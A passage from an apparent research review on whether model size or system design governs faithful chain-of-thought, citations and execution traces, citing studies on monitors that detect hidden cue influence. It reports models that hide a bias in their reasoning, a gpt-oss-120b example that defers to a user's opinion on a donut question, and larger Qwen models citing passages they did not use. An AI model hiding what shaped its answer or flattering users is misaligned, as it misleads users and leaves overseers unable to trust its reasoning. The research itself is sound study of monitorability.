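The larger OLMo model disclosed much more than the smaller one by one method and somewhat less by the other, so the direction of the effect depends on the method. The two OLMo models also come from different releases. In the other two pairs, the newer model disclosed more by both methods without being larger. Young concludes that training and model family predict disclosure better than size does. That is plausible, but it rests on a few pairs that differ in several ways.

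*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on questions without planted hints and also found that "thinking" models, which developers had trained to reason at length, were generally more faithful than others. These models still took unfaithful shortcuts and gave justifications that hid a bias.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested their own training method on three sizes of Qwen3. The model answers a question twice, once with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and once without it. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer to the other version. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it. Hase and Potts then train the first model on the successful rewrites.

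In one question from an advice forum, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The user adds "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it still gave in to the user but made this visible to the reader. It wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would have answered yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

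Hase and Potts score the monitor on two things at once:

```
score = √(share of influenced answers it catches
          × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

catches 12%, clears 100%:  √(0.12 × 1.00) = 35%
```

Before the training, the models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35%. After it, they scored 61% and 70% respectively, on cues that neither had seen in training. Model size therefore made no difference before training, but the larger model improved more with it.

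Hase and Potts also tested two changes that any builder could make. The best of four prompts for the 235B model explained the test to it in advance. This helped, but the score was still 25 points below what training achieved. For gpt-oss-120b, raising the reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think for longer, left the score roughly flat. Training therefore improved disclosure much more than either prompting or model size did. However, for cues that argued against an option, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%, so the models had not learned to disclose every kind of influence.

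OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, but this is not evidence about the effect of model size, because Astra also differs from earlier models in training and capability.

### The claim applied to each question

The builder and the model's provider mostly determine whether a record exists and reaches the person who needs it, since they decide whether to log prompts, return a summary of the reasoning or show links. Citations are the exception because the model usually has to write them. In the PwC comparison, GPT-5.4 produced a report with citations for every question, while OSS-120B, using the same agent, did so for only 40%. A minimum of capability is necessary, but above it a larger model adds little.

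The completeness of an execution trace also depends on design. Chen and colleagues' judge identified more of the decisive steps in TraceElephant when the log included the agents' inputs. But a builder can't guarantee that displayed reasoning will include an influence the model tends to omit, though prompts help a little and training helps more.

The evidence suggests that system design affects citation support more than the choice of model does, although the same design can work well with one model and poorly with another. Changing the search depth affected GPT-5.4's results more than any switch between models did. Rao and colleagues' link checker almost eliminated dead links for three large commercial models but not for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

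Model size affects whether citations and displayed reasoning are faithful to how a model produced its answer. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, larger Qwen models more often answered from memory while citing passages they hadn't used. A larger model's answer also depends more on its displayed reasoning in some tasks and less in others. Training can have a large effect too, but Khan and Bhuyan found no clear improvement in citations from rewarding correct answers.

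System design can still help with faithfulness by taking work away from the model. Lanham and colleagues describe a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. The program is then certain to have produced the answer, whatever the model's size. The HR assistant's calculator gives the same certainty for one step, but it doesn't show why the model chose that expression or rounded the result up. Lanham and colleagues also cite Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that splitting a question into smaller ones made answers depend more on the written reasoning.

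How the interface presents a record clearly affects whether people can use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to accept wrong answers that came with sources, and readers found far more planted mistakes in plain steps than in a plan followed by its execution. None of the experiments with users isolated the effect of model size, so they show that design matters but not that it matters more than model size.

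Developers who use an LLM judge to read their logs need both a good design and a good model, because the log limits what anyone can find and the judge's capability determines how much of that they do find. In Zhu and Pu's artificial runs, judges almost never found the faulty step when the log left out the content, and their accuracy varied widely even with the full log.

None of these studies varies both system design and published model size while keeping training the same. The Qwen3 family would allow a reasonable approximation. Researchers could run its 4B, 30B and 235B models in the same research system, with a limit of either 2 or 50 tool calls. They could give the agent that writes the report either the original extracts or another agent's notes. They would then check whether the full text of the cited pages supports the report's claims, and test faithfulness by changing a fact in the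 retrieved text.

A study would need about 700 independent citations for each combination of model and setting to detect a 10-point difference between the effect of search depth on a small model and on a large one. Citations from the same report are not independent, so in practice a study would need more.
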